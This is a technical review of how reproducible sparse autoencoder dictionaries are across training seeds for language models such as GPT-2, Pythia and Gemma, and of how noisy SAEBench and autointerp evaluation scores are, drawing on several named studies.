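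The theorem, which Song and colleagues adapt from Hillar and Sommer, then says that there is a set of

$$n = k\binom{m}{k}^2$$

sparse codes that pins the dictionary down. If two dictionaries both meet the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting activations exactly, with at most $k$ active latents each time, they contain the same directions up to order and scale.

The theorem requires every activation to be an exact combination of at most $k$ features, and the data to cover the possible combinations very thoroughly. For 16 latents with three active at once, the formula gives 940,800 activation vectors, about 19 times as many as the 50,000 in Song and colleagues' synthetic test. For 16,384 latents with 20 active, it gives roughly $10^{133}$, while they trained their SAEs of that size on 500 million tokens. The theorem therefore can't guarantee anything for a real language model. However,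 the number of vectors it specifies is sufficient rather than necessary, and TopK SAEs recovered the synthetic features almost perfectly from far fewer examples.

Song and colleagues also argue that TopK training pushes a dictionary towards the spark condition. Their proof assumes that the encoder recovers every $k$-sparse code exactly from the activation that the code produces. An ordinary SAE with more latents than dimensions ($m > d$) can't do this when $k$ is 2 or more. Recovering any two active latents at any strengths would require each encoder row to have an inner product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with all the others. The product $W_{\text{enc}}W_{\text{dec}}$ would then be the $m \times m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$, but the product's rank can't exceed $d$. The argument therefore describes an ideal that TopK SAEs may approach, but doesn't establish that they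 are reproducible.

The spark condition isn't necessary for useful recovery either. In another synthetic experiment, Song and colleagues used 40 features in 8 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. The condition failed because 8 dimensions can't contain 16 linearly independent directions, but TopK SAEs still recovered the features best when $k$ was 8. Recovery fell sharply for smaller $k$ and gradually for larger $k$.

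### Several bases for one plane

Uniqueness can fail when three or more features share a plane. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so these features violate the spark condition for any $k$ above 1. When two of them are active together, their sum is a point in the plane that many other pairs of directions could also produce. An SAE can then describe the plane well with many different sets of latents, and the seed may determine which set it learns.

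Gerasimov and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 32 dimensions. They created 80 features with unrestricted directions and 20 that all lay in one plane, then summed eight randomly chosen features to make each activation. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds found the 80 unrestricted features nearly every time. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true directions poorly, but the space they spanned was more similar between runs than expected by chance.

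A follow-up test showed that the data still contained information about the 20 individual features. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's latents were. But when they put these centres into the dictionary, froze them and retrained the encoder, explained variance didn't improve, so the reconstruction loss would not push longer training towards these more accurate directions.

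Language models may well contain planes and other low-dimensional regions. Paulo and Belrose mention evidence that some concepts have no single direction, and suggest that different seeds may divide such concepts differently. The synthetic test shows that a shared plane is enough to cause seed dependence, but Gerasimov and colleagues built the plane into the test, so it doesn't show whether the same thing happens in a real model.

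### Ninety-six dictionaries for GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on real activations from layer 7 of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and a $k$ of 64, and was trained on one billion tokens. Each latent can be compared with those in the 95 other runs, so the reappearance rate of a latent that recurs half the time has a standard error of 0.05.

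The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable, which leaves 38% in between. Their comparisons concern the two extremes:

| | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which a latent fires | 0.18% | 0.44% |
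| Descriptions containing "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| Descriptions containing "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| Effective rank of the directions, divided by 768 | 0.59 to 0.65 | 0.80 to 0.81 |

A language model wrote the descriptions, and the two rows about them count only descriptions that predicted the latent's activity reasonably well. Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to constructions, such as "no longer" and similar negations. Using the descriptions alone, GPT-5 told the two groups apart in 88 of 100 test cases; guessing would get about 50 right.

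Unstable latents also matter less for reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of latents from each group, with four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often. By the average rates in the table, this removes about 1.6 times as many activations from the unstable group. Yet explained variance hardly changed when they removed unstable latents and fell much further when they removed stable ones. GPT-2's next-token predictions showed the same pattern.

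Unstable latents can still be useful. The result concerns averages over large groups, and a latent with little effect on the average token can matter a great deal on the few tokens where it fires. Gerasimov and colleagues also initialized an SAE with latents that had high reappearance rates and trained it further. Some of its latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

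The last row of the table, effective rank, bears on the idea that one region can have several bases. Effective rank measures how many dimensions a set of directions uses, and it equals 768 if they spread evenly over the whole space. Unstable latents use fewer dimensions than an equally large sample of stable ones, and the region they use is similar in every run. The main dimensions of one run's unstable latents capture another run's unstable latents almost as well as its own. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable latents by their decoder directions worked about equally well on other runs.

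Different seeds therefore find different latents in much the same part of the space. This agrees with the synthetic test, but an effective rank of 0.59 means about 450 dimensions, far more than the two in a plane. The region might contain many small groups of interchangeable directions, or the instability might have another cause. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises from interchangeable directions.

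Rarity may also explain why seeds find different latents. Song and colleagues built synthetic data with 800 features in ten groups, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs with only 80 latents. The number of latents per group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so common groups got more than their proportional share and the SAEs recovered rare ones poorly. In their TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, the average cosine between matched latents rose steadily with frequency, from 0.51 for latents that fire at most 2.4 times per million tokens to 0.96 for those that fire at least 26,700 times. The relationship isn't strict, since Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of unmatched latents that fire more often than latents shared by all nine of their runs.

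One control helps separate these explanations from plain training failure. Gerasimov and colleagues applied the same SAE training to a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The share of stable latents fell sharply, leaving most latents unstable across a wide range of cosine cutoffs. SAE training therefore does not produce stable latents from just any activations. Many of the random model's latents still had high autointerp scores, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

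The other control varied training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell at first and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. If unfinished training were the whole explanation, the unstable share should have kept falling towards zero. The plateau fits better with an ambiguity in the loss, although local minima that runs don't escape with more data could also cause it.

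### Width, sparsity and layer

Paulo and Belrose varied the settings of their TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M one at a time. Overlap between runs fell as the dictionary got wider and as $k$ increased, and it rose with longer training. It was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. They argue from these trends that feature absorption is not the main cause of the differences between runs, because absorption gets worse with a smaller $k$ and with longer training, but both raised the overlap.

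The effect of $k$ also appears in Gerasimov and colleagues' data for GPT-2, where the unstable share rose from 5.3% at $k = 32$ to 11.8% at $k = 80$. But a smaller $k$ isn't always better. Song and colleagues tried values from 20 to 640, and PW-MCC was highest at 20 for Pythia-160M and at 80 for Gemma-2-2B. An SAE with too few active latents may have to merge several features into one, and different runs may merge them differently.

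The evidence on width is more mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents in three layers each of GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. From the narrowest to the widest, the stable share fell in seven of the nine layers, in line with Paulo and Belrose's result, and rose in the earliest layers tested in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The unstable share fell in four layers and rose in five. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M it rose from 9.6% to 46.8% when the width doubled from 32,768 to 65,536, while in layer 4 of the same model it fell from 10.9% to 4.9%. A study of a single layer could therefore find that greater width raises or lowers either share.

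In some models, the share of unstable latents is lower in deeper layers. With 16,384 latents, it fell from 21.9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3.1% in layer 10, and from 4.2% in layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B to 0.5% in layer 18. Pythia-160M didn't show a consistent trend.

Small differences in these percentages mean little. Two tables in the paper report results for what appear to be identical settings, a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents in layer 7 of GPT-2, but they give unstable shares of 9.8% and 8.0%, and stable shares of 52.2% and 44.7%.

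### Whether TopK or ReLU is more reproducible

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty share more latents between runs than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed this and measured the size of the difference. These are some of their results for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents:

| Architecture | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
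|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several values of $k$ at once.)

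At an L0 of about 60, ReLU is much more reproducible than TopK but explains less variance, which Gerasimov and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Worse reconstruction can't be the whole reason ReLU is more reproducible. The ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 is less sparse than the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32, but it explains almost as much variance and its unstable share is about nine times smaller. JumpReLU with an L0 of 93 explains as much variance as TopK with a $k$ of 80, and its unstable share is about a third as large.

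An L1 penalty may make seeds agree more because it distinguishes between codes that have the same TopK loss. Suppose two latents at right angles can represent a point in a plane with strengths 1 and 1, while another pair needs strengths 1.5 and 0.8. Both pairs use two latents and reconstruct the point exactly, so the TopK loss is the same for either. The L1 penalty is lower for the first pair, whose strengths add up to 2.0 rather than 2.3. Over many points, the penalty is lower for some bases of the plane than for others, so the basis that training finds depends less on the seed.

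Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking in both their synthetic test and two language models. Their TopK SAEs had a PW-MCC of 0.818 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.474 for ReLU with L1. On Gemma-2-2B, the scores were 0.790 and 0.572. Several differences in design could explain why even studies of real language models disagree.

Latents that never learned anything are the most likely cause of Song and colleagues' low ReLU scores. PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, and they report that their ReLU SAEs had many dead or very rarely active latents, which lowered the average. On Pythia-160M, such latents would match at about the chance level of 0.14. If the remaining ReLU latents were as consistent as those of TopK, about half of the dictionary would have to be at chance level to bring the average down to 0.474. On Gemma-2-2B, just under a third would be enough. Gerasimov and colleagues'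 ReLU SAEs can't have had many such latents, because a dead latent with a random direction would count as unstable, and only 0.3% of their latents were unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents. The two teams' results may therefore differ partly because their ReLU SAEs didn't work equally well.

Song and colleagues chose the setting with the highest PW-MCC separately for each architecture, so the TopK and ReLU dictionaries they compared also differed in sparsity (L0). On Pythia-160M, the best settings were the strongest L1 penalty and the smallest $k$ they tried, so a stronger penalty or a smaller $k$ might have scored higher. On Gemma-2-2B, the best settings for both architectures were inside the range they tried, and the gap between the architectures was smaller.

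The comparisons also used different language models. The two that favour ReLU used GPT-2, and those that favour TopK used Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The effects of width and depth differ from model to model, so the effect of architecture could too. In Song and colleagues' experiments, for example, JumpReLU scored 0.495 on Pythia-160M, close to ReLU, and 0.741 on Gemma-2-2B, close to BatchTopK.

The synthetic result has two weaknesses. Song and colleagues gave the TopK SAEs the true number of active features, which is unknown for a language model. They also drew feature strengths from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU latent can only add its direction, so an SAE needs two latents to represent one feature in both signs, but the ReLU SAEs had only one latent per feature. A TopK encoder avoids this problem if it keeps the sign of its responses. The paper's proof defines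 TopK this way, although an appendix says that TopK typically follows a ReLU. If the experiment used the signed version, the ReLU SAEs' failure may have had nothing to do with the L1 penalty.

The evidence for ReLU on GPT-2 is stronger because it comes from two teams and holds at equal sparsity. Only a comparison on the other models, with matched L0 and a separate count of dead latents, would show whether the advantage is general.

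### What the seed changed

Most of these results come from runs that differed only in their initial weights. Like Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues kept the data order fixed, using the same random numbers in every run to draw training examples from a buffer. Song and colleagues also describe their runs as differing only in initialisation. The overlap figures from these studies therefore measure how much runs with different initial weights agree under one data order. Changing the data order as well can make runs diverge further, so the figures may overstate the overlap a team would get by repeating someone else's training from scratch.

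The initial weights are probably not the only source of disagreement. In the test of archetypal SAEs described earlier, ordinary TopK SAEs with the same starting dictionary still disagreed to some extent, which must have come from something else that differed between the runs, such as the encoder's initial weights or the order of the data. Training with every combination of a few initialization seeds and a few data orders would separate these two sources, since comparing runs that differ only in data order would measure its effect.

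Agreement between seeds may also depend on the training data. According to Gerasimov and colleagues' summary of FaithfulSAE, a method by Cho and colleagues, text from an outside source can be partly unlike anything the language model normally represents. Cho and colleagues instead trained SAEs on text generated by the model and reported better agreement between seeds, though the summary gives no figure for the improvement. This suggests that a reproducibility result for one training corpus may not hold for another.

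### Methods that make runs agree more

If the loss leaves too much open, an obvious remedy is to constrain it. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain the relation between encoder and decoder. An ordinary SAE learns the encoder row $e_j$ and the decoder direction $w_j$ of a latent separately. But if a single latent is to reconstruct a vector along $w_j$ perfectly, then $e_j \cdot w_j$ has to equal 1. Aligned training builds this into the encoder. It learns a free vector $a_j$ and computes

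$$e_j = a_j + \frac{1 - a_j \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_j \rVert^2}\, w_j ,$$

which always has an inner product of 1 with $w_j$. This adds no settings to tune and slightly reduces the number of parameters.

For TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, decoder directions were more similar between aligned runs than between standard runs throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung plot this difference but do not state its size. They trained on only 50 million tokens, so the method may make runs converge sooner without increasing their final similarity. Aligned training also nearly eliminated dead latents, which made up around 20% of the roughly 4,000 latents in their standard ReLU SAEs. Having fewer dead latents would by itself raise the average similarity over the whole dictionary. The method does not seem to harm reconstruction, which improved at most settings, but it does not determine which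 of several bases for a plane a run learns, because every basis can satisfy the constraint.

Penalising large weights had a larger effect but also a more serious drawback. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. Among latents that had not collapsed, the share that matched between runs in both encoder and decoder rose from under 2% to about 35%. But around 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 at a $k$ of 40.

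The gain looks much smaller as a count of shared latents than as a percentage. Under 2% of 16,384 latents is fewer than 330, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600. The paper suggests that most of the benefit may come from finding a suitable dictionary size and that an unpenalised SAE with about 1,500 latents might do as well, but it leaves that comparison to future work. The baseline is also unusually low compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on Pythia-160M by nearly the same rule, so the penalty may help less in a more stable set-up. Of 300 surviving latents sampled from the penalised SAE, 115 didn't get a valid description, compared with none of 300 from the ordinary one.

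Another idea is to put the latents in a fixed order of importance. Gerasimov and colleagues report that a method by Wang, Quach and colleagues, which trains increasingly long prefixes of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation, improved consistency, but they don't say by how much. Results for two related designs conflict. HierarchicalTopK had an unstable share of 2.8%, compared with 9.8% for TopK at the same $k$, and its explained variance was 0.016 lower. But Song and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested prefixes, were less consistent than the BatchTopK SAEs they build on, with a PW-MCC of 0.627 against 0.766 on Pythia-160M and 0.584 against 0.740 on Gemma-2-2B. Training only a few large nested groups doesn't fix the order within each group, so a complete ordering might still work better.

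Archetypal SAEs restrict the directions themselves, but the evidence for them is weak because their stability came from the shared starting point. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried them on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues had more success when they changed how the loss weights errors. Unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction, so they may lie in directions where activations vary little, which have little effect on the squared error. Giving errors in these directions more weight reduced the share of unstable latents but made explained variance much worse.

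Their best results came from combining several runs without changing the loss. They pooled the latents of many SAEs, adding them one at a time and skipping any whose direction had a cosine of 0.7 or more with one already in the pool. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 pooled latents that had the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary one and nearly the same explained variance. An SAE initialized with the least reproducible latents did worse than one initialized with random weights and given the same brief training.

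The main drawback is the compute needed to train the source SAEs. A modest number is enough to remove most of the unstable latents, but even ten take about ten times the compute of a single run. The selection also discards latents that appear in only one run, including any that are rare and easy to interpret, like the one for Supreme Court citations. Gerasimov and colleagues selected latents by how often they turn up in ordinary runs, then judged the new SAE by the same measure. A more demanding test would build two pools from separate sets of runs and check whether the resulting dictionaries agree.

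## How much a score changes when the same dictionary is scored again

Evaluation noise, the variation among repeated scores of one fixed SAE, is the easiest kind to measure because nobody has to retrain anything.

### Five seeds on four public SAEs

Chanin ran the SAEBench metrics with five evaluation seeds on four public SAEs. Two are Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 and 16,000 latents ("65k" and "16k"). The other two are for GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and have about 32,000 latents each. The study took about 40 hours on one GPU, or about two hours per SAE for each seed. By comparison, training one of Chanin's own SAEs took 3 to 12 hours.

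These are the main results for the 65k SAE, with the standard deviations for the other three SAEs in the last column. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | Standard deviation on 16k / GPT-2 / Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.003 |
| sae-probes, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.001 / 0.001 / 0.003 |
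| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.003 / – / – |
| Sparse probing, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.004 / 0.003 / 0.004 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.003 / 0.003 / 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.004 / 0.006 / 0.003 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 0.008 / – / – |
| TPP, $N=500$ | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.006 / 0.009 / 0.004 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.009 / 0.005 / 0.006 |
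| SCR, $N=500$ | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.037 / 0.060 / 0.007 |
| TPP, $N=50$ | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.025 / 0.006 / 0.003 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.015 / 0.003 / 0.003 |

(SAEBench has RAVEL data only for Gemma-2-2B.)

For the metrics in the first five rows, noise is small on every SAE, with standard deviations of 0.004 or less. For SCR and TPP, the noise is less consistent between SAEs. Chanin writes that the standard deviations differ by up to about a factor of two. That fits SCR at $N=10$, but the factor is about eight for SCR at $N=500$ and TPP at $N=50$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but if the true noise were equal, the largest of four such estimates would be more than 4.5 times the smallest only about 5% of the time. It therefore isn't safe to assume that SCR or TPP is equally noisy on every SAE.

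The CV can mislead when the mean is close to zero. TPP has the same standard deviation at $N=10$ and $N=500$, but the CVs are 39% and 2.8% because the mean is much lower at $N=10$. When comparing SAEs, the standard deviation matters relative to the gaps between good and bad ones. Chanin also scored an SAE with random weights and a threshold that gave it the same L0 as the 16k SAE. It got an autointerp score of 0.694 in a reduced version of the benchmark, and the trained SAE got 0.790. A gap of 0.01 in autointerp is therefore about a tenth of the distance between a random SAE and a trained one, even though the scale runs from 0 to 1.

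RAVEL's disentangle score varies much less than the two scores it averages. On the 65k SAE, the standard deviation is 0.019 for cause and 0.018 for isolation, but only 0.001 for their average. The correlation between cause and isolation must therefore be close to −1. Presumably the mask that RAVEL trains sometimes produces a stronger edit, which changes the target fact more often but also disturbs the related facts.

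Chanin also compared the 16k SAE's average scores with the single scores that Karvonen and colleagues had published for it. Most differed by 0.012 or less, but SCR at $N=500$ averaged 0.302 in Chanin's runs, compared with the published 0.344. That difference is unremarkable given the standard deviation of 0.037.

### The minimum reliable difference

Suppose someone scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the gap $\Delta$ between the scores could be evaluation noise. If the SAEs are equally good and each score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gap has variance $2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is known, 95% of such gaps would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or $2.77\,\sigma$.

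In practice, $\sigma$ is unknown, and Chanin estimates it by the standard deviation $s$ of five runs. Five runs leave a lot of uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for $\sigma$ extends from about $0.6\,s$ to $2.9\,s$. The right multiplier therefore comes from the $t$ distribution with $5-1=4$ degrees of freedom, which has 2.776 in place of 1.96:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s .$$

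The minimum reliable difference between two scores is $3.93s$. For sae-probes at $k=5$, $s$ is 0.002 and the minimum is $3.93 \times 0.002 = 0.008$, so scores of 0.800 and 0.805 don't show that one SAE is better. For SCR at $N=500$, the minimum is $3.93 \times 0.022 = 0.086$, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.43 is also too small. For TPP at $N=10$, the minimum of 0.039 is larger than the 65k SAE's score of 0.025, so one run couldn't distinguish this SAE from one with a score of zero.

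The smallest thresholds are approximate because Chanin appears to have calculated them from rounded standard deviations. For sae-probes at $k=5$, the mean and CV imply that $s$ is between 0.0015 and 0.0020, so the threshold is between 0.006 and 0.008.

The test rejects the hypothesis of equal quality when the observed gap exceeds the threshold of $3.93\,s$. It cannot reliably detect a true gap of that size, because the observed gap will fall below the threshold about half the time.

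The formula also assumes that the noise in the two scores is independent. By default, SAEBench uses the same seed for every SAE, so the probing tasks test both SAEs on the same examples, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the gap is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. A correlation of 0.5 would lower the threshold from $3.93\,s$ to $2.78\,s$. Running both SAEs with the same few seeds and taking the standard deviation of the differences would measure this effect directly.

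Averaging over repeated evaluations lowers the threshold further. With $S$ runs for each SAE, Chanin gives

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S} ,$$

which works out as follows:

| Runs per SAE | Degrees of freedom | $t$ | $\sqrt{2/S}$ | Threshold | SCR, $N=500$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.303 | 1.000 | 4.30 $s$ | 0.095 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.776 | 0.816 | 2.27 $s$ | 0.050 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.306 | 0.632 | 1.46 $s$ | 0.032 |
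| 10 | 18 | 2.101 | 0.447 | 0.94 $s$ | 0.021 |

Chanin's paper gives thresholds of about $1.6\,s$ for three runs and $1.0\,s$ for five, which do not follow from the formula but match what it would give without the factor $\sqrt{2}$, since $2.776/\sqrt{3} = 1.60$ and $2.306/\sqrt{5} = 1.03$. That would be the margin of error for one SAE's average rather than for the difference between two. The mistake makes the thresholds about 30% too small. With three runs per SAE, an SCR gap of 0.04 would exceed the printed threshold of $1.6\,s$, or 0.035, but not the correct threshold of 0.050.

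The degrees of freedom in the formula apply when $s$ is estimated from the runs of the two SAEs being compared. Two runs of each SAE therefore give a higher threshold than one run of each with Chanin's $s$, which was estimated from five runs. If Chanin's $s$ is used throughout, $t$ stays at 2.776, and the threshold for five runs of each SAE is $1.76\,s$.

### Where the noise comes from

Part of the noise depends on how many tasks a metric averages over. Sparse probing averages over 35 tasks, so by the estimate in the first section, the test samples alone should give it a standard deviation of about 0.002. The measured standard deviations at $k=5$ are not far above that, at 0.003 to 0.004. At $k=1$, the 65k SAE has a standard deviation of 0.009. A classifier that uses only one latent depends heavily on which latent is selected, and if two latents separate the training examples about equally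 well, a new sample can change the selection. With five latents, changing one matters less.

The larger number of tasks in sae-probes should reduce noise by a factor of $\sqrt{113/35}$, or 1.8. On both Gemma SAEs, the reduction at $k=1$ is larger than that, so something else must also help. Chanin also credits the cross-validated penalty, which makes the result less dependent on one fixed setting of the classifier. But on the Llama SAE, sae-probes has no advantage at $k=1$, where both metrics have a standard deviation of 0.003.

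SCR and TPP use only two datasets each. SCR also divides by the accuracy gap between the oracle classifier and the biased one, which magnifies any error. If that gap is 0.2, an error of 0.004 in the accuracy after zeroing becomes an error of 0.02 in the score. The classifiers train on random batches of 16 examples, and Chanin reports that the batch size and the penalty both affect the score. On the 65k SAE, SCR's standard deviation rises from 0.003 at $N=2$ to 0.022 at $N=500$.

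Another problem with TPP at small $N$ is that the signal is close to zero. Zeroing ten of 65,000 latents barely reduces the targeted classifier's accuracy. The metric then subtracts the average drop in the other classifiers' accuracy, which is also small, and both measurements have error.

Autointerp has two main sources of noise, the language model's answers and the random choice of 1,000 latents. To separate them, Chanin ran a version that scores the same 1,000 latents every time. On the 65k SAE, this cut the standard deviation from 0.004 to 0.002. Since variances add, the choice of latents would account for three quarters of the variance. The standard deviation fell less on the other SAEs, from 0.003 to 0.002 on GPT-2 and from 0.004 to 0.003 on Llama, and it stayed at 0.003 on the 16k SAE. With five runs per version, the share due to the choice of latents is very uncertain.

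Fixing the latents makes the score more repeatable, but not necessarily more accurate. The fixed set averaged 0.846 on the 65k SAE and 0.829 on the 16k SAE, compared with 0.839 and 0.820 for random sets. The fixed latents were probably somewhat easier to describe than average, and rescoring them would never reveal this. Scoring two SAEs with the same seed doesn't cancel the sampling error between them, because the numbering of latents is arbitrary. Chanin suggests looking for ways to select latents that carry over from one training run to another.

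Sampling noise grows as the sample shrinks. Using 200 latents instead of 1,000 should multiply the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$, which would raise it from 0.003 to about 0.007 for the 16k SAE. Chanin observed a standard deviation of 0.010 in three runs with 200 latents.

Some published comparisons use even fewer latents. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs and scored 1,000 latents from each for interpretability. They then tested steering on a random 100 of these, adding each latent's direction to the activations to change what the model writes. Across the 90 SAEs, the interpretability and steering scores had a rank correlation of only 0.30. Random error in either score pulls the correlation towards zero, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger.

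### Changing the autointerp pipeline

Chanin's reruns used the same text, prompts and judging model each time. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested what happens when such choices change. They studied BatchTopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. In their standard pipeline, Google's Gemini Flash reads the ten passages that activate a latent most and writes a description. A second call to Gemini Flash then evaluates the description with one of four metrics:

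- Simulation: the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires, and the score is the correlation with its actual activations.
- Detection: the scorer sorts ten activating passages from ten random ones. A score of 0.5 is chance level. This is the closest of the four to the SAEBench metric.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.
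- Purity: the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, and the score measures how well the latent's activations rank passages with the concept above those without it.

Van der Ben and colleagues varied the corpus (the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and code from GitHub), the random draw of ten passages from the top 100 (five draws), the explainer (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini) and the wording of each description (the original and three paraphrases). They varied one factor at a time and aimed for about 250 latents per experiment. For comparison, they also scored BatchTopK, Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs with the standard pipeline. The table shows the percentage of variance from each of these five sources, with Pythia-160M first and Apertus-8B second.

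| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

The four pipeline choices together account for at least 85% of the variance in every case. (The paper's main text gives some slightly different percentages, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia-160M, but this doesn't change the conclusion.)

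These shares don't translate directly into the reliability of a ranking. The pipeline shares reflect how much the score of the same latent changes, whereas a benchmark reports an average over many latents, in which independent changes largely cancel. Architecture can't be measured in the same way, because the latents of different SAEs don't correspond to each other. A fairer comparison looks at how far the average score moves. For Pythia-160M, the published averages give these differences between the highest and the lowest:

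| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.138 | 0.646 | 0.013 | 0.036 | 0.154 |
| Detection | 0.033 | 0.018 | 0.006 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Fuzzing | 0.039 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Purity | 0.007 | 0.321 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.020 |

By this measure, the choice between the two explainers affects every metric less than architecture does. Corpus affects detection and fuzzing more than architecture does, simulation about as much, and purity less. Draws have by far the largest effect on simulation and purity.

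The effect of draws is suspiciously large. If every latent had its own independent draw, the average simulation score over more than 200 latents should vary by only about 0.02, but it ranges from −0.12 to 0.52 on Pythia-160M. The five draws also rank in the same order on Apertus-8B, with similar averages, and the same is true of purity. Most likely, each draw took the same positions from every latent's list of top passages, which shifted all latents' scores together. Van der Ben and colleagues describe average scores as stable across most conditions, but draws are a clear exception for simulation and purity. Moving from the worst draw to the best would raise the same SAE's simulation score by 0.65, about four times the largest gap between architectures.

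How a benchmark arranges its passages can also affect scores. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined an OpenAI simulation benchmark that lists each neuron's most activating passages first. A rule that ignores the description and always predicts activity on the first five passages reached a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. The best rule of this kind reached only 0.015 on windows cut from ordinary text at random positions.

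### Reliable averages, unreliable latents

For individual latents, van der Ben and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} .$$

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if every latent keeps its score when the pipeline changes and near 0 if the scores are mostly noise. On Pythia-160M, simulation scores had an ICC of 0.86 across wordings and 0.57 across explainers, but about zero across corpora and draws. Detection scores were somewhat more consistent overall, with ICCs of 0.82 across wordings, 0.75 across explainers, 0.15 across corpora and 0.18 across draws. The ICC for fuzzing never exceeded 0.35 on either model. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped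 with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance.

For one latent of the Pythia SAE, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The noise in the simulation score must therefore come from the evaluation rather than the description, so checking whether descriptions agree would not reveal it.

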